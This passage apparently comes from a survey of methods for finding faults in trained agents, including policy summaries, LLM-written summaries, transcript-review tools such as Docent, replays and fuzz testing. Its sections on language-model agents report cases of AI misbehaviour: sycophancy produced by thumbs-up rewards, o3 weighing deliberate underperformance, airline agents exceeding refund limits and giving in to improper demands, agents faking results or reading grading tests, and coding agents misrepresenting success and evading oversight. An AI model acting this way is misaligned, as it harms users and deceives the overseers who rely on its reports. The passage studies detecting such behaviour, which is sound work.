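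*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update after which GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. One of several training changes was to reward answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI then tested the update on a small number of users, partly by counting the same thumbs-up ratings. The good results contributed to the decision to release it, even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Behaviour produced by a biased training reward is likely to score well on a test that shares the bias.

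### Flaws that both versions share

If both versions drive past an ambulance, π₁(s) = π₂(s) and there is no disagreement to show. This is likely to happen often, since developers usually train the new version in the same simulator as the old one, with much the same reward. An empty list of disagreements means only that the two versions behaved alike in the runs the program tried.

The same problem affects automated comparisons. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, train a second agent, the challenger, on recordings of the agent they want to test. They run both from the same starting states and report a bug wherever the challenger earns more reward. For a simulated one-legged robot, the average scores were close, at 3,162 for the original and 3,204 for the challengers. Two-hour searches still found about 1,740 cases each in which the challenger earned more reward, however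 small the difference.

He and colleagues argue that a challenger's failure to do better confirms that the original agent is close to optimal. This seems too strong. The challenger learns only from the original's recordings and aims for the same reward, so it could easily have the same blind spots.

Comparing the new policy with a more independent one might expose a flaw that both versions share. For example, a developer could compare the new car with a simple driver hand-programmed to pull over for ambulances. If the simulator included ambulances, the two would act differently as soon as one appeared. The developer would need to rank the disagreements carefully, because the car's own Q-values might reflect only the time lost by pulling over.

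## Written summaries by language models, for game agents and for language-model agents

Most of the summaries described so far are clips or images, and viewers have to work out the pattern for themselves. A written summary can state the pattern directly, including facts that no clip can show, such as that the fear-water frog never jumps onto a log. But a language model can also write a convincing sentence about something that never happened, whereas even a badly chosen clip shows something the agent really did.

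### Turning recorded steps into prose

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, had a language model describe the policies of agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In the main task, Unlock, the agent has 70 steps to pick up a key and open a door. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, extended the work to Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In MiniGrid the method works like this:

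1. The agent plays 50 episodes, and a program records every step.
2. Hand-written rules turn each observation and action into words, for example that a locked door is ahead with a key to the left, and that the agent turns left.
3. The program lists these captions in order, with the episode number, the step number and the reward so far.
4. GPT-4 Turbo receives this text, the rules of the game, and instructions to look for recurring patterns, performance figures, variation between episodes and how far the agent can see.
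5. The model writes ten summaries. A second model converts each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the program averages the ten lists. It keeps the summary that ranks fifth in closeness to the average, because the closest ones tend to be too general and the farthest ones too specific.

If the record is too long to read at once, as in Crafter, the model summarises it in parts and then summarises the summaries.

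Rare failures can easily get lost in the last step, when the program keeps only the most typical of the ten drafts. If each draft has a 20% chance of mentioning a particular failure, there is an 89% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but at best about a 20% chance that the failure reaches the reader.

The captions may also leave out important information. They describe what the agent observes, so if a car cannot represent ambulances, its captions will not mention them. A developer could instead write the captions from the simulator's own data, though nobody has tested this. If the simulator included ambulances, the language model would then have an advantage over any method based on Q-values, because it has learned from text that cars should pull over for them.

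Admoni and colleagues trained two agents for Unlock and added a third that acts at random. The goal-directed agent has a wide view and opens the door in 93% of episodes. The short-sighted agent sees only a 3 × 3 patch of the grid and succeeds in 77%, so its narrow view is much like a planted fault. The random agent never succeeds.

### Checking the text against experts

Six graduate students who had trained reinforcement learning agents each watched a two-minute video per agent. They wrote their own descriptions, following nearly the same instructions as the model. The researchers then split every text into single claims and gave 1 point for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none:

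recall = points for the expert's claims / number of the expert's claims

precision = points for the model's claims / number of the model's claims

If an expert made four claims, and the model's summary fully matched two and partly matched one, recall would be 2.5 / 4 = 0.625. Low recall means that the model left things out. For precision, the experts also read the claims they hadn't made and said whether they agreed, so low precision suggests that the model made things up.

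Across the eight agents the experts judged, recall averaged 0.840 and precision 0.839. Four of the eight fell below 0.8 on one or both measures, although Admoni and colleagues describe both as consistently above 0.8. Recall also depended heavily on the expert. For the goal-directed agent, it was 0.50 against one expert's description and 0.92 against another's.

These scores show good agreement, but the precision figure is a weak test of whether the model made things up. The model had read 50 episodes, while the experts had seen two minutes of video, so they could hardly check a claim about how consistent the agent was across episodes. They may have accepted any claim that sounded plausible.

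All the experts rejected one claim, that an agent crossing a room "frequently checks for walls". Admoni and colleagues present it as a rare case of invention. However, the 2025 version also prints a full summary of the goal-directed agent, and a comparison with the paper's own data turns up more problems:

- The model wrote that it had analysed 70 episodes, but the researchers had recorded 50. It probably took the number from the 70-step limit in its instructions.
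- It attributed a "limited perception range" to the agent and suggested widening its view. The paper describes this agent as seeing every cell in front of it.
- It found no evidence of the agent getting stuck, and described no failed episodes. An agent that fails 7% of the time has only about a 3% chance of succeeding in all 50 (0.93⁵⁰).

The second error is the most serious for someone looking for flaws. The model described the short-sighted agent in nearly the same way, also attributing its decisions to its immediate field of vision. A reader would have concluded that both agents were short-sighted, and could not have told from the summaries that only one was. The instructions may have caused the error, since they told the model to work out the agent's field of vision and warned that the agent might not see the whole grid. The experts still gave the summary of the goal-directed agent a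 precision of 0.864.

GPT-4 Turbo was already old when the 2026 version appeared. A current model might well make fewer mistakes, but nobody has repeated the expert comparison with one.

### Preferred by three in four, but not more accurate

Admoni and colleagues then compared the texts with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study of 192 people. Each participant watched two minutes of an agent's play, then rated a text summary and a video summary of the same agent. Participants rated the text higher on all eight questions, and 75.5% thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

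One of the eight questions was about how accurate the summary was. The answers are still opinions, because participants could check the text only against the two-minute video.

In the second task, which had correct answers, each participant received one kind of summary and had to pick out the agent it described from three 20-second videos. Participants did this for all three Unlock agents, and both groups did better than chance.

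| Agent | Odds ratio | p for accuracy | p for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Short-sighted | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.0008 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between texts and videos for any agent, and the odds ratios fall on both sides of 1. The 2025 paper's claim that the texts "match or surpass" the videos is therefore too strong. Text readers were significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent, but not significantly more accurate.

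The written summaries did as well as the videos, which is still respectable because matching a text to a video is probably harder than matching two videos. But participants only had to recognise an agent, not say what was wrong with the short-sighted one. If they had been asked, those with the text could have copied the answer from it. A better test of written summaries would include some false claims and check whether readers noticed them.

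The language model had read only what the agent saw, did and earned, so any reason it gave for the agent's behaviour was a guess. Participants' comments suggest that many people wouldn't realise this. One participant had noticed the agent making apparently random turns and was pleased to read an explanation for them. Another believed they had learned from the text the "strategies and code" the agent was using.

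### Summaries of a team

An ordinary algorithm can also produce written rules, which avoids the problem of a language model making things up. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026; first released in November 2025) does this for teams of agents that each act on their own limited view, such as robots in a search and rescue mission.

For each run, their program builds a diagram showing which tasks had to come before others. Suppose robot 1 completes task A and then C, while robot 2 completes B and then helps with C. The diagram places A and B before C but has no arrow between A and B, because the robots share no clock, so the order of those two tasks is unknown. Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram includes all of each agent's tasks and preserves their order.

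In the user study, 20 people saw this information as a table of who did what and a list of ordering rules, covering the three most common plans from 100 runs. For comparison, they also saw a set of flowcharts, one per agent, side by side. They answered six questions with each format, such as whether one task must always come before another.

Participants got an average of 4.25 of the six right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts, a significant improvement. Response times were about the same. Participants rated the new summaries significantly higher on completeness, but not on understanding, satisfaction, level of detail, usefulness for action, reliability or trust, even though they had learned their scores before giving the ratings. Boggess and colleagues suspect that people liked the familiar layout of the flowcharts.

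This is the opposite of the result for Admoni's texts, which people preferred but did no better with. The sample was small, and none of the questions was about a fault. The summaries record only which agents completed which tasks, and in what order, so they would not show a robot driving dangerously between two tasks.

Showing only the three most common plans can also leave out much of an agent's behaviour. In a separate computer test with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. Three plans would represent only 3% of those runs, so a reviewer would be unlikely to see a rare failure.

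### Agents whose record is already text

An agent built on a language model needs no captions, because its transcript already contains its instructions, its written reasoning, the commands it sends to tools such as a web browser, and the results. The reasoning can reveal something that the final answer doesn't. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on purpose and then answered honestly.

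Long transcripts are still hard to review. *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, introduces Docent, a tool that uses language models to summarise, group and search transcripts. A user can ask, for example, whether an agent did anything irrelevant to its task, and Docent returns the matching passages.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and used Docent to check 2,184 of the transcripts with GPT-5. For each behaviour they were looking for, they wrote a rubric with instructions for deciding whether a transcript contains it. GPT-5 applied the rubrics to one transcript at a time and flagged the matches. The researchers then read a sample of the flagged runs.

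Some of what they found was costly misbehaviour by agents acting as airline staff:

- One agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000.
- Another refunded $200 for a delay when its instructions allowed $100.
- Several booked business class for customers who had asked for economy.

On other benchmarks, some agents that had to reproduce a paper's results by running its code guessed the results, and some programming agents returned fixed numbers instead of doing a calculation.

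Success rates did not reveal all of these flaws. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, GPT-5 flagged 45% of successful runs for violating an instruction, compared with 67% of failed ones. For instance, an agent might name the right bar but claim without checking that it has wheelchair access.

Kapoor and colleagues also found from the transcripts that some of the worked examples supplied with the standard airline agent were actual test questions. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs, and they threw out the scores. The airline misbehaviour described above comes from the same agent, so it shows what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often.

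A flagged transcript still needs to be read. Kapoor and colleagues report eight cases in which a web agent came across the answer to its task in a published copy of the benchmark or in a paper. In two of the three cases they print, the agent carried on without using the answer. A reader who saw only a count of eight might assume that the agent had cheated in all of them.

### How often the model reader is right

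Kapoor and colleagues checked flagged runs by hand for three of their rubrics. GPT-5 was right in 87% of 49 AssistantBench runs flagged for violating instructions, and in 94% of 36 airline runs. It was right in all 31 runs flagged because an agent had checked its own work. They did not do this check for the rubric on shortcuts and cheating, so the paper gives no accuracy figure for the behaviour that attracted the most attention.

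They checked only flagged runs, so they could find false alarms but not misses. They explain that misses are much harder to find in transcripts this long.

Kirgis and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, measured both in 2026. They returned to the airline benchmark and looked for faulty tasks among its 50, such as those where the official answer broke the airline's own policy. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read failed runs alongside the policy and the answer key, and had to cite evidence from the transcript. The researchers also checked every task by hand and counted 25 as faulty. A team at Amazon had done its own manual check.

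| Checker | Tasks flagged | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 1 |
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 4 | 5 |

Both models missed very little but raised many false alarms, while the second human team missed a lot and raised few. The models' pattern is better for a first pass, because a person can dismiss a false alarm by reading the evidence. Kirgis and colleagues likewise advise evaluators to concentrate on avoiding misses when events are rare and serious, such as an agent deleting a database.

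The count of misses may be too low, because the researchers started from the models' flags before checking each task by hand, so their list of faults was not independent of the models. The models were also looking for faults in the test, so the figures may not apply to faults in an agent.

The same paper used a model reader to look for a flaw in the agents. In 13 of the sound tasks, a simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. The model reader flagged every run in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same average score on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. The precision and recall figures cover only the search for faulty tasks, so it is unclear how many of the flags for giving in were right.

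One objection to using a model as the reader is that it brings back the original problem, because someone must now check that model too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reader. This seems right for narrow questions, but it is less convincing for an open request to summarise what went wrong, where the model must also decide what counts as a fault.

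### From single flags to whole reports

Newer tools let the language model do more of the analysis. Transluce's *Docent Agent* can compare one model's failed runs with another's successful runs on the same tasks, and write a report on the main reasons for the difference. The user may never open a transcript, so a mistake in the report could easily go unnoticed.

Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (June 2026) addresses part of this problem. An analysis plan splits the work into steps. Typically, a model first answers one question about each transcript, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and a later step groups the answers by cause. The user can inspect each step's inputs, instructions and outputs, and so trace a doubtful conclusion back to the transcripts behind it.

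The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends a similar staged procedure, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives the details. Evaluators can interpret some findings without statistics. For example, if many transcripts contain refusals, the test may be underestimating what the model can do.

Model readers are most useful for large collections. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of misrepresenting success and of evading oversight, each in about 2% of sessions. A person reading a small random sample could easily miss them. Transluce published the full transcripts of two examples, so outsiders can at least check those.

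People can also judge an agent's behaviour themselves from a shorter record. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that reports what a coding agent did, including the files it opened and the outside services it contacted. Two of the researchers read 264 of these reports, all from tasks on which the agent had passed every test in all three runs. They still found activity unrelated to the task. Some agents had explored the system they were running on, some had contacted irrelevant services, and some had read the test files used to grade them.

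### What the summaries leave out

No published study seems to have measured how much language models omit or invent when they summarise agent transcripts, or compared how many faults reviewers find with and without such summaries. The closest evidence is the expert comparison for game agents and the accuracy of yes-or-no flags, which are much simpler than written summaries.

Invented claims are easier to control than omissions. If the model has to cite a passage for every claim, a reviewer can check the claim against it. Requiring the model to cite the steps in which the goal-directed agent failed to see something might have ruled out the false claim that the agent was short-sighted. But citations don't help a reviewer find events that the model never mentioned.

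When faults are rare, checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts is a poor way to look for omissions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a serious fault, and the model flags 30 transcripts, 15 of them correctly. A reviewer who reads those 30 would find that half the flags are false alarms. The other five faults are among the 970 unflagged transcripts, and if she reads 100 of those, she has about a 58% chance of finding none. She could then reasonably conclude that the model misses almost nothing, although it missed a quarter of the faults.

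Planted faults are a more efficient test. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out AI research, used them to prepare a model that inspects finished runs. The researchers added obvious and subtle cheating to six real transcripts, along with harmless edits that might look suspicious. They adjusted the inspector's instructions until it could tell the cheating from the harmless edits, then had GPT-5 inspect 46 runs. It found agents that had copied results from other runs, combined the best numbers from incompatible set-ups, or made results up.

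Six altered transcripts are enough to improve the instructions, but far too few to estimate how often the inspector misses faults. Even if it caught all six, its true detection rate could be as low as 61%, since an inspector with that rate would catch all six about 5% of the time (0.61⁶). If it caught all 60 of 60 planted faults, its rate would be 95% or higher by the same reasoning.

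## Summaries compared with full replays

A summary saves time by leaving out most of the record, which may cause reviewers to miss faults. Testing this requires comparing summaries with complete recordings, but researchers have usually compared them with other footage of the same length. The Pac-Man experiments, for example, compared HIGHLIGHTS only with other sets of five clips, not with all 50 games.

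Amir and Amir give two reasons for not showing people full recordings. Much of a recording is dull, as when a self-driving car sits in traffic for an hour. People may also give up on a long recording or stop paying attention, and so miss important states. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

### How many clips would it take?

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a flaw is visible in a fraction p of all clips, and a viewer who sees one of those clips notices the flaw with probability q. The chance that k random clips reveal it is

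1 − (1 − pq)ᵏ

If the flaw shows in 1% of clips and the viewer never overlooks it, five clips reveal it only 4.9% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 299 clips, or about 25 minutes of footage at five seconds each. A good selection rule raises the share of clips that show the flaw, while wandering attention lowers q:

| Clips watched | Share showing the flaw | Chance of noticing it in such a clip | Viewing time | Chance of finding the flaw |
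|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 random | 1% | 100% | 25 seconds | 4.9% |
| 5 from a helpful rule | 20% | 100% | 25 seconds | 67% |
| 5 from a rule that ranks the flaw low | 0% | 100% | 25 seconds | 0% |
| 299 random | 1% | 100% | 25 minutes | 95% |
| 299 random | 1% | 50% | 25 minutes | 78% |

A bad ranking is much worse than no ranking. Suppose the recordings make up 1,000 clips, and the ten that show the flaw have the lowest importance scores. A reviewer who watches them in ranked order has to sit through 990 clips, which takes 82 minutes, before she reaches one that shows the flaw. In random order, she would reach one at about clip 91 on average.

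Watching every clip doesn't guarantee success either. If a tired reviewer watches all 1,000 clips but has only a 10% chance of noticing the flaw each of the ten times it appears, she has a 65% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This takes her 83 minutes, and her chance is slightly lower than that of someone who watched five clips chosen by the helpful rule. Which method works better depends on how good the rule is and how quickly the reviewer's attention fades.

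The formula also counts every flawed clip as a separate chance to notice the flaw, but a viewer who doesn't understand the flaw may miss it every time. None of the 60 people in the Space Invaders study identified the flaw from full replays, and more footage would hardly have helped them.

### Fourteen decisions in two hours

Studies in which people followed an agent through whole games give an idea of how long this takes and how much people miss. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran two-hour sessions with 124 students who had no AI training. The researchers built a simple game in which a tank has to attack one of the objects around it, gaining points for damaging enemies and losing points when it or its allies take damage.

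They explain in their longer report, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals* (2020), that they kept the game simple because people watching a richer strategy game can become so engrossed that they miss the events researchers want to ask about. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), Penney, Dodge and colleagues had found that even experienced StarCraft players missed important events because there was so much to look through.

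Participants followed 14 decisions in order, covering four of the agent's lives. For each decision, they predicted which object the tank would attack, then saw what it did. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. One group saw only the game, and the other groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both.

The agent's value estimates had a fault that Anderson and colleagues call paranoia. The agent often predicted heavy penalties for damaging allies, even when it was attacking an enemy. The training algorithm caused this because it learns the value of a policy that sometimes acts at random, and random attacks sometimes hit allies. The agent stopped acting at random after training, but the pessimistic estimates remained.

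Only 8 of the 124 people described this fault, and all eight had seen reward bars. More people may have noticed it, since they were asked only a general question about how the agent worked. People who saw only the game had little chance of finding the fault, because the trained agent apparently attacked an ally only when it had no other option, so its behaviour looked sound. A full replay shows everything the agent did but doesn't show the estimates behind those actions.

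The tank also tended to go on suicide missions when its health was low. To notice this, viewers had to follow its health from one decision to the next, which a few separate clips might not allow. The pattern was visible in the footage, but only 15 people mentioned that the agent behaved differently near death.

People did not get better at predicting the agent's next move as they saw more of the game, though their accuracy varied a lot from one decision to another. Explanations could also hinder them. The group shown both maps and bars ran out of time 17 times, against 10 for the other three groups combined. On three decisions, that group made the worst predictions and the group with no explanation made the best.

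### After-action review

People may do better with a procedure to follow. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, set out the steps of the review, based on US Army debriefings, that Khanna and colleagues later tested. A facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's objective. For each decision under review, the reviewer then:

1. says what she thinks should happen next;
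2. watches the replay and describes what did happen;
3. says why she thinks it happened, and reads the agent's explanation;
4. says what she would change, and whether she would let the agent make such decisions for her.

After the last decision, she looks back over the whole game.

Dodge and colleagues tried this on Tug of War, the strategy game from the search-tree studies. In their first study, 11 students reviewed a game of 22 rounds. Pilot tests had shown that a two-hour session was too short to cover every decision, so the students analysed every third one and the last, eight in all. This took about 50 minutes. At the same rate, all 22 would take about two and a quarter hours, so reviewing a replay can take much longer than watching it, which would take 11 minutes here at 30 seconds a round.

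Most of the students found that the procedure helped them organise their thoughts. But several became certain of the agent's long-term plan, even though the agent looked only two steps ahead. Watching a whole game may make it easier to infer a plan that doesn't exist.

The second study gave 22 students about ten minutes for each of seven decisions, which the researchers had picked for their effect on the result. Students who saw the agent's search tree reported nine bugs, and those who saw only the value the agent gave to each action reported four. All four were objections to the agent's strategy, such as not spending its money near the end. Students with the tree could also point to predictions that had turned out to be wrong. The researchers also counted confusion about an explanation as a bug report, and had no list of real faults to check the reports against.

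Khanna and colleagues later added such a list. Their participants watched a sped-up replay that stopped at two decisions, and spent 10 to 40 minutes on each decision. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour sessions were too short for people to find all ten errors.

| Study | Decisions examined | Time for each | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 14, over four lives | Up to 8 minutes (12 for the first) | 8 of 124 people described the paranoia | 116 people didn't mention it |
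| Dodge and colleagues, second study | 7, from a 37-round game | About 10 minutes | 13 bug reports from 22 people | Unknown |
| Khanna and colleagues | 2, from one lost game | 10 to 40 minutes | 23% of errors with the structured review, 8% without | 77% and 92% |

*After-Action Review for AI* and the study by Khanna and colleagues both used replays of a whole game, but neither had people analyse every decision. Someone had to choose which moments to examine, much as a summary algorithm selects which moments to show.

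*How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* used the same review procedure, but its ten participants had to rank agents the researchers had altered, not find faults. The participants did well overall but needed more detailed explanations to tell apart agents of similar quality.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies gave another group a short summary of the same games. The paranoia and the ten errors were also in the agents' estimates and predictions, which neither clips nor replays show without an added explanation. The low scores are good evidence that reviewing whole games is slow and unreliable, but they don't show that clips would have worked better.

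Few studies, if any, have compared summaries with full replays on the same planted faults. Rachum and colleagues reviewed the main studies in which people used explanations to find faults, including the ones with Frogger, Space Invaders and the query tool. They report that none compares explanation methods on a controlled set of faults. The Space Invaders study used full replays, but every participant watched them, so no group relied on summaries alone.

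Rachum and colleagues are planning a benchmark that could come close to comparing summaries with full replays. In one condition, the language model gets no explanation method and has to find the fault from the code, the agent's parameters and the environment. Comparing this with a condition that supplies HIGHLIGHTS clips would show whether the clips help an investigator who can also run the agent freely. The result might not apply to people, since a language model's attention probably doesn't fade the way a person's does.

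A direct test could be simple. Each participant would review one agent, either sound or with a planted fault, without knowing which. One group would watch a summary, another would watch random clips of the same total length, and a third would watch every recorded episode. Everyone would then say what, if anything, was wrong. The researchers would need to report reviewing time along with faults found and false alarms, because finding slightly more faults may not justify 200 times as much viewing.

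### What selection loses

Clips chosen for their importance are poor evidence of how often something happens. Suppose a summary of car B from the first section includes its collision with the pedestrian as one of five clips. A viewer could easily think that the car crashes on one trip in five, when the real figure is one in 100. Watching a recording of 100 trips would give her a better estimate, but still an imprecise one, because one accident in 100 trips is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

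A complete record also shows when a fault occurs. Lam and colleagues found 663 impossible immortals in the strategy agent's predictions, and 611 of them came at the last decision before the agent lost, where they affected about a sixth of the predicted states. A clip of a single example would not reveal this pattern, which might help a developer work out the cause.

A short clip also leaves out any cause of a failure that comes before the clip starts. People who used highlights to look for the hidden trigger complained about this. By contrast, the participant who gave the highest-scoring description of the paranoid tank had followed its reasoning from the start. They wrote that by the third decision the tank expected its own destruction to be worth points, because it had little health left and would soon be able to attack only allies. It therefore chose large, healthy targets that would do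 it the most damage.

Repeated mistakes are also easier to see across a full game. A student in the study by Dodge and colleagues noticed that the agent "keeps assuming an attack on the bottom and not defense on the top". A single clip could show one wrong forecast, which might be bad luck. A viewer needs several rounds to see that the agent keeps making the same mistake.

Each clip in a summary could come with a count of similar moments and a link to the full episode. A reviewer could then watch the full replay only when a clip looked odd. This wouldn't help with a fault that never looks odd in a few seconds of video.

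Two of the faults that Rachum and colleagues propose are of this kind, and both affect an agent that cools a data centre. In one, the agent keeps changing its temperature settings in a way that saves energy at each moment but breaks temperature limits over a longer period. In the other, a sensor reads 5°C too high, so the agent would probably overcool the building all day. A clip of either might show only a small, reasonable adjustment. A full replay would contain the evidence, but a person would have to watch for hours and remember the numbers. A simple chart of the temperatures over a week would probably reveal both faults sooner.

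## Automated diagnostics: searching for failures without a viewer

A program doesn't get bored, so it can check a building's temperature log for every day of the year or run a simulated car on a million roads. To search for failures in a policy, it needs:

- a simulator that it can start in many different situations;
- a test for failure, which marks each run as passed or failed, for example by checking whether the car hit a wall;
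- a search rule, which determines the situation to try next.

The simplest search rule, random testing, draws situations at random from those the simulator can produce. It is slow when failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a policy fails less than once in n runs, a tester needs about 3n runs without a failure. Uesato and colleagues imagine a self-driving car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving, and which would have to test-drive its car for at least that distance.

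### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that has to stay on its feet. The trained agent fell about once in 110,000 runs, which is far too rarely for a program to learn what makes it fall. Earlier versions had fallen much more often during training, so the researchers used those falls instead:

1. During training, a program records each starting situation, how far training has progressed and whether the agent fails.
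2. A neural network learns from these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. To test the final agent, the program draws many starting situations at random and runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. It repeats step 3 with new situations until the agent fails.

This saves time because a prediction takes much less computation than a run. The table shows the effort needed to find one failure, as a median over five agents per task.

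| Failure | Random testing | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car hits a wall | 1,000 runs (2.7 hours) | 5 runs (1.1 minutes, plus 5 to train the predictor) |
| Humanoid falls | 110,000 runs (77 hours) | 33 runs (6 minutes, plus 70 to train the predictor) |

The predictor also helps to estimate how often an agent fails. The program tests hard situations more often than they normally occur, so it has to give each failure there less weight:

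estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ w c

Here c is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise, and w is how often the situation normally occurs divided by how often the program tests it. Suppose 1% of roads have a sharp bend, and the car crashes on a tenth of those and nowhere else. The true failure rate is 0.1%, and 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of producing no crashes. If half of the 1,000 tests use sharp bends, there will be about 50 crashes, each with a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, which is again 0.1%.

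A failure predictor could help a developer choose which version of a policy to release. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. Using the predictor, they chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected.

The method assumes that the final agent fails in the same kinds of situations as its weaker versions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor has little to learn from if a fault first appears late in training.

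### Altering near misses

Fuzzing is an older technique from software testing, in which a program feeds another program large numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, applied it to policies. Their method doesn't need training records. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, set out how it works:

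1. The program runs the policy from a set of random starting situations and records the rewards.
2. It alters each situation slightly and runs the policy again. The change in reward is the situation's sensitivity.
3. It picks a situation from this pool, with a probability proportional to sensitivity. If three situations have sensitivities of 8, 1 and 1, it picks the first 80% of the time.
4. It alters that situation and runs the policy.
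5. If the policy fails, the program saves the case. If the policy survives but earns less than before, or goes through an unusual sequence of states, the altered situation joins the pool.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the testing budget runs out.

Suppose a car earns 90 points when it starts 40 metres behind a lorry and 60 points when it starts 35 metres behind. The program adds the second start to its pool because the reward is lower, and a further change to 30 metres might cause a crash. The falling reward guides the search towards the failure.

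Mazouni and colleagues rebuilt the method and gave it 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks. It found more failures than random testing on every task except landing a simulated spacecraft, where it found about the same number. But the check for unusual sequences, which was the method's main novelty, didn't help. Without it, the method always found at least as many failures, and found 33% more in the driving simulator CARLA. The check also more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA.

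They also found bugs in the original code. On one task, a bug filled the pool with the final states of finished runs instead of their starting states, so later tests could begin after the agent had already failed. An automated search needs checking too, because a high count of failures may come from bugs in the search program.

### How much better than random testing?

Failures are hardest to find when a policy is already good. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tested agents that failed in fewer than 0.25% of random tests. They compared existing methods with one that uses a person's hint about which situations are hard, such as those with a high initial speed. This method tries those situations first and spreads its other tests evenly. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure.

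| Task | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Human hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Land a spacecraft | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Keep a humanoid walking | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

MDPFuzz did much worse than random testing on the pole task because every successful run earns 500 points. A run that nearly fails earns as much as an easy success, so falling rewards can't guide the search toward failures. On the hill task, the situations where the car fails are surrounded by others with low rewards, and MDPFuzz found a failure quickly.

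The table overstates MDPFuzz's success on the hill task because it leaves out the 2,000 runs MDPFuzz first needed to fill its pool. With those runs included, MDPFuzz needed about 2,096 tests, hardly fewer than random testing. The initial runs would be more worthwhile for a tester who wants to find many failures.

The hint cut the number of tests by more than half on every task, even on the hill task, where it was slightly wrong about where the car would fail. People may therefore be more useful for suggesting where to search than for watching the runs. But a hint directs the search only to dangers somebody has thought of, so the remaining tests, which are spread evenly, have to find the others.

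Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzing methods with random testing on three tasks of increasing complexity. They counted all crashes instead of stopping at the first, and MDPFuzz found the most. Random testing beat many of the methods on simple tasks. Methods designed to explore, such as SeqDivFuzz, found a wider variety of crashes than MDPFuzz, and retraining agents on those crashes tended to improve reliability the most.

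### Predicting the whole run

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, published in October, developed the idea of learning from training records. Earlier predictors use only the starting situation and the final result of each training run. DreamTest also uses every step in between to train a world model, a network that predicts the agent's next action and what will happen after it. Starting from a new parking layout, for example, the world model can generate a whole imagined run without using the simulator. It then scores the layout:

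score = Σ (probability that the run ends at step t) × (predicted probability of failure at step t)

Suppose an imagined run has a 50% chance of ending at the first step, where the probability of failure is 0.2. Otherwise it ends at the second step, where the probability of failure is 0.9. Its score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. The program averages the scores of several imagined runs for each layout, then tests the layouts with the highest averages in the real simulator.

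Each method in the comparison could submit 50 situations to the simulator. The table shows how many new failures they found on average.

| Task | DreamTest | Best earlier predictor | Random testing and MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | Under 1 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4 at most |
| Driving on a winding track | 12.2 | 6.8 | Under 1 |

Learned predictors clearly find more failures per run than random testing. DreamTest's lead over the best earlier predictor is less certain and was not statistically significant for the humanoid. The first two columns also show the best result from up to three search rules. On the parking task, DreamTest found 14.5 failures with one rule and 6.6 with another, and a tester wouldn't know in advance which rule to use.

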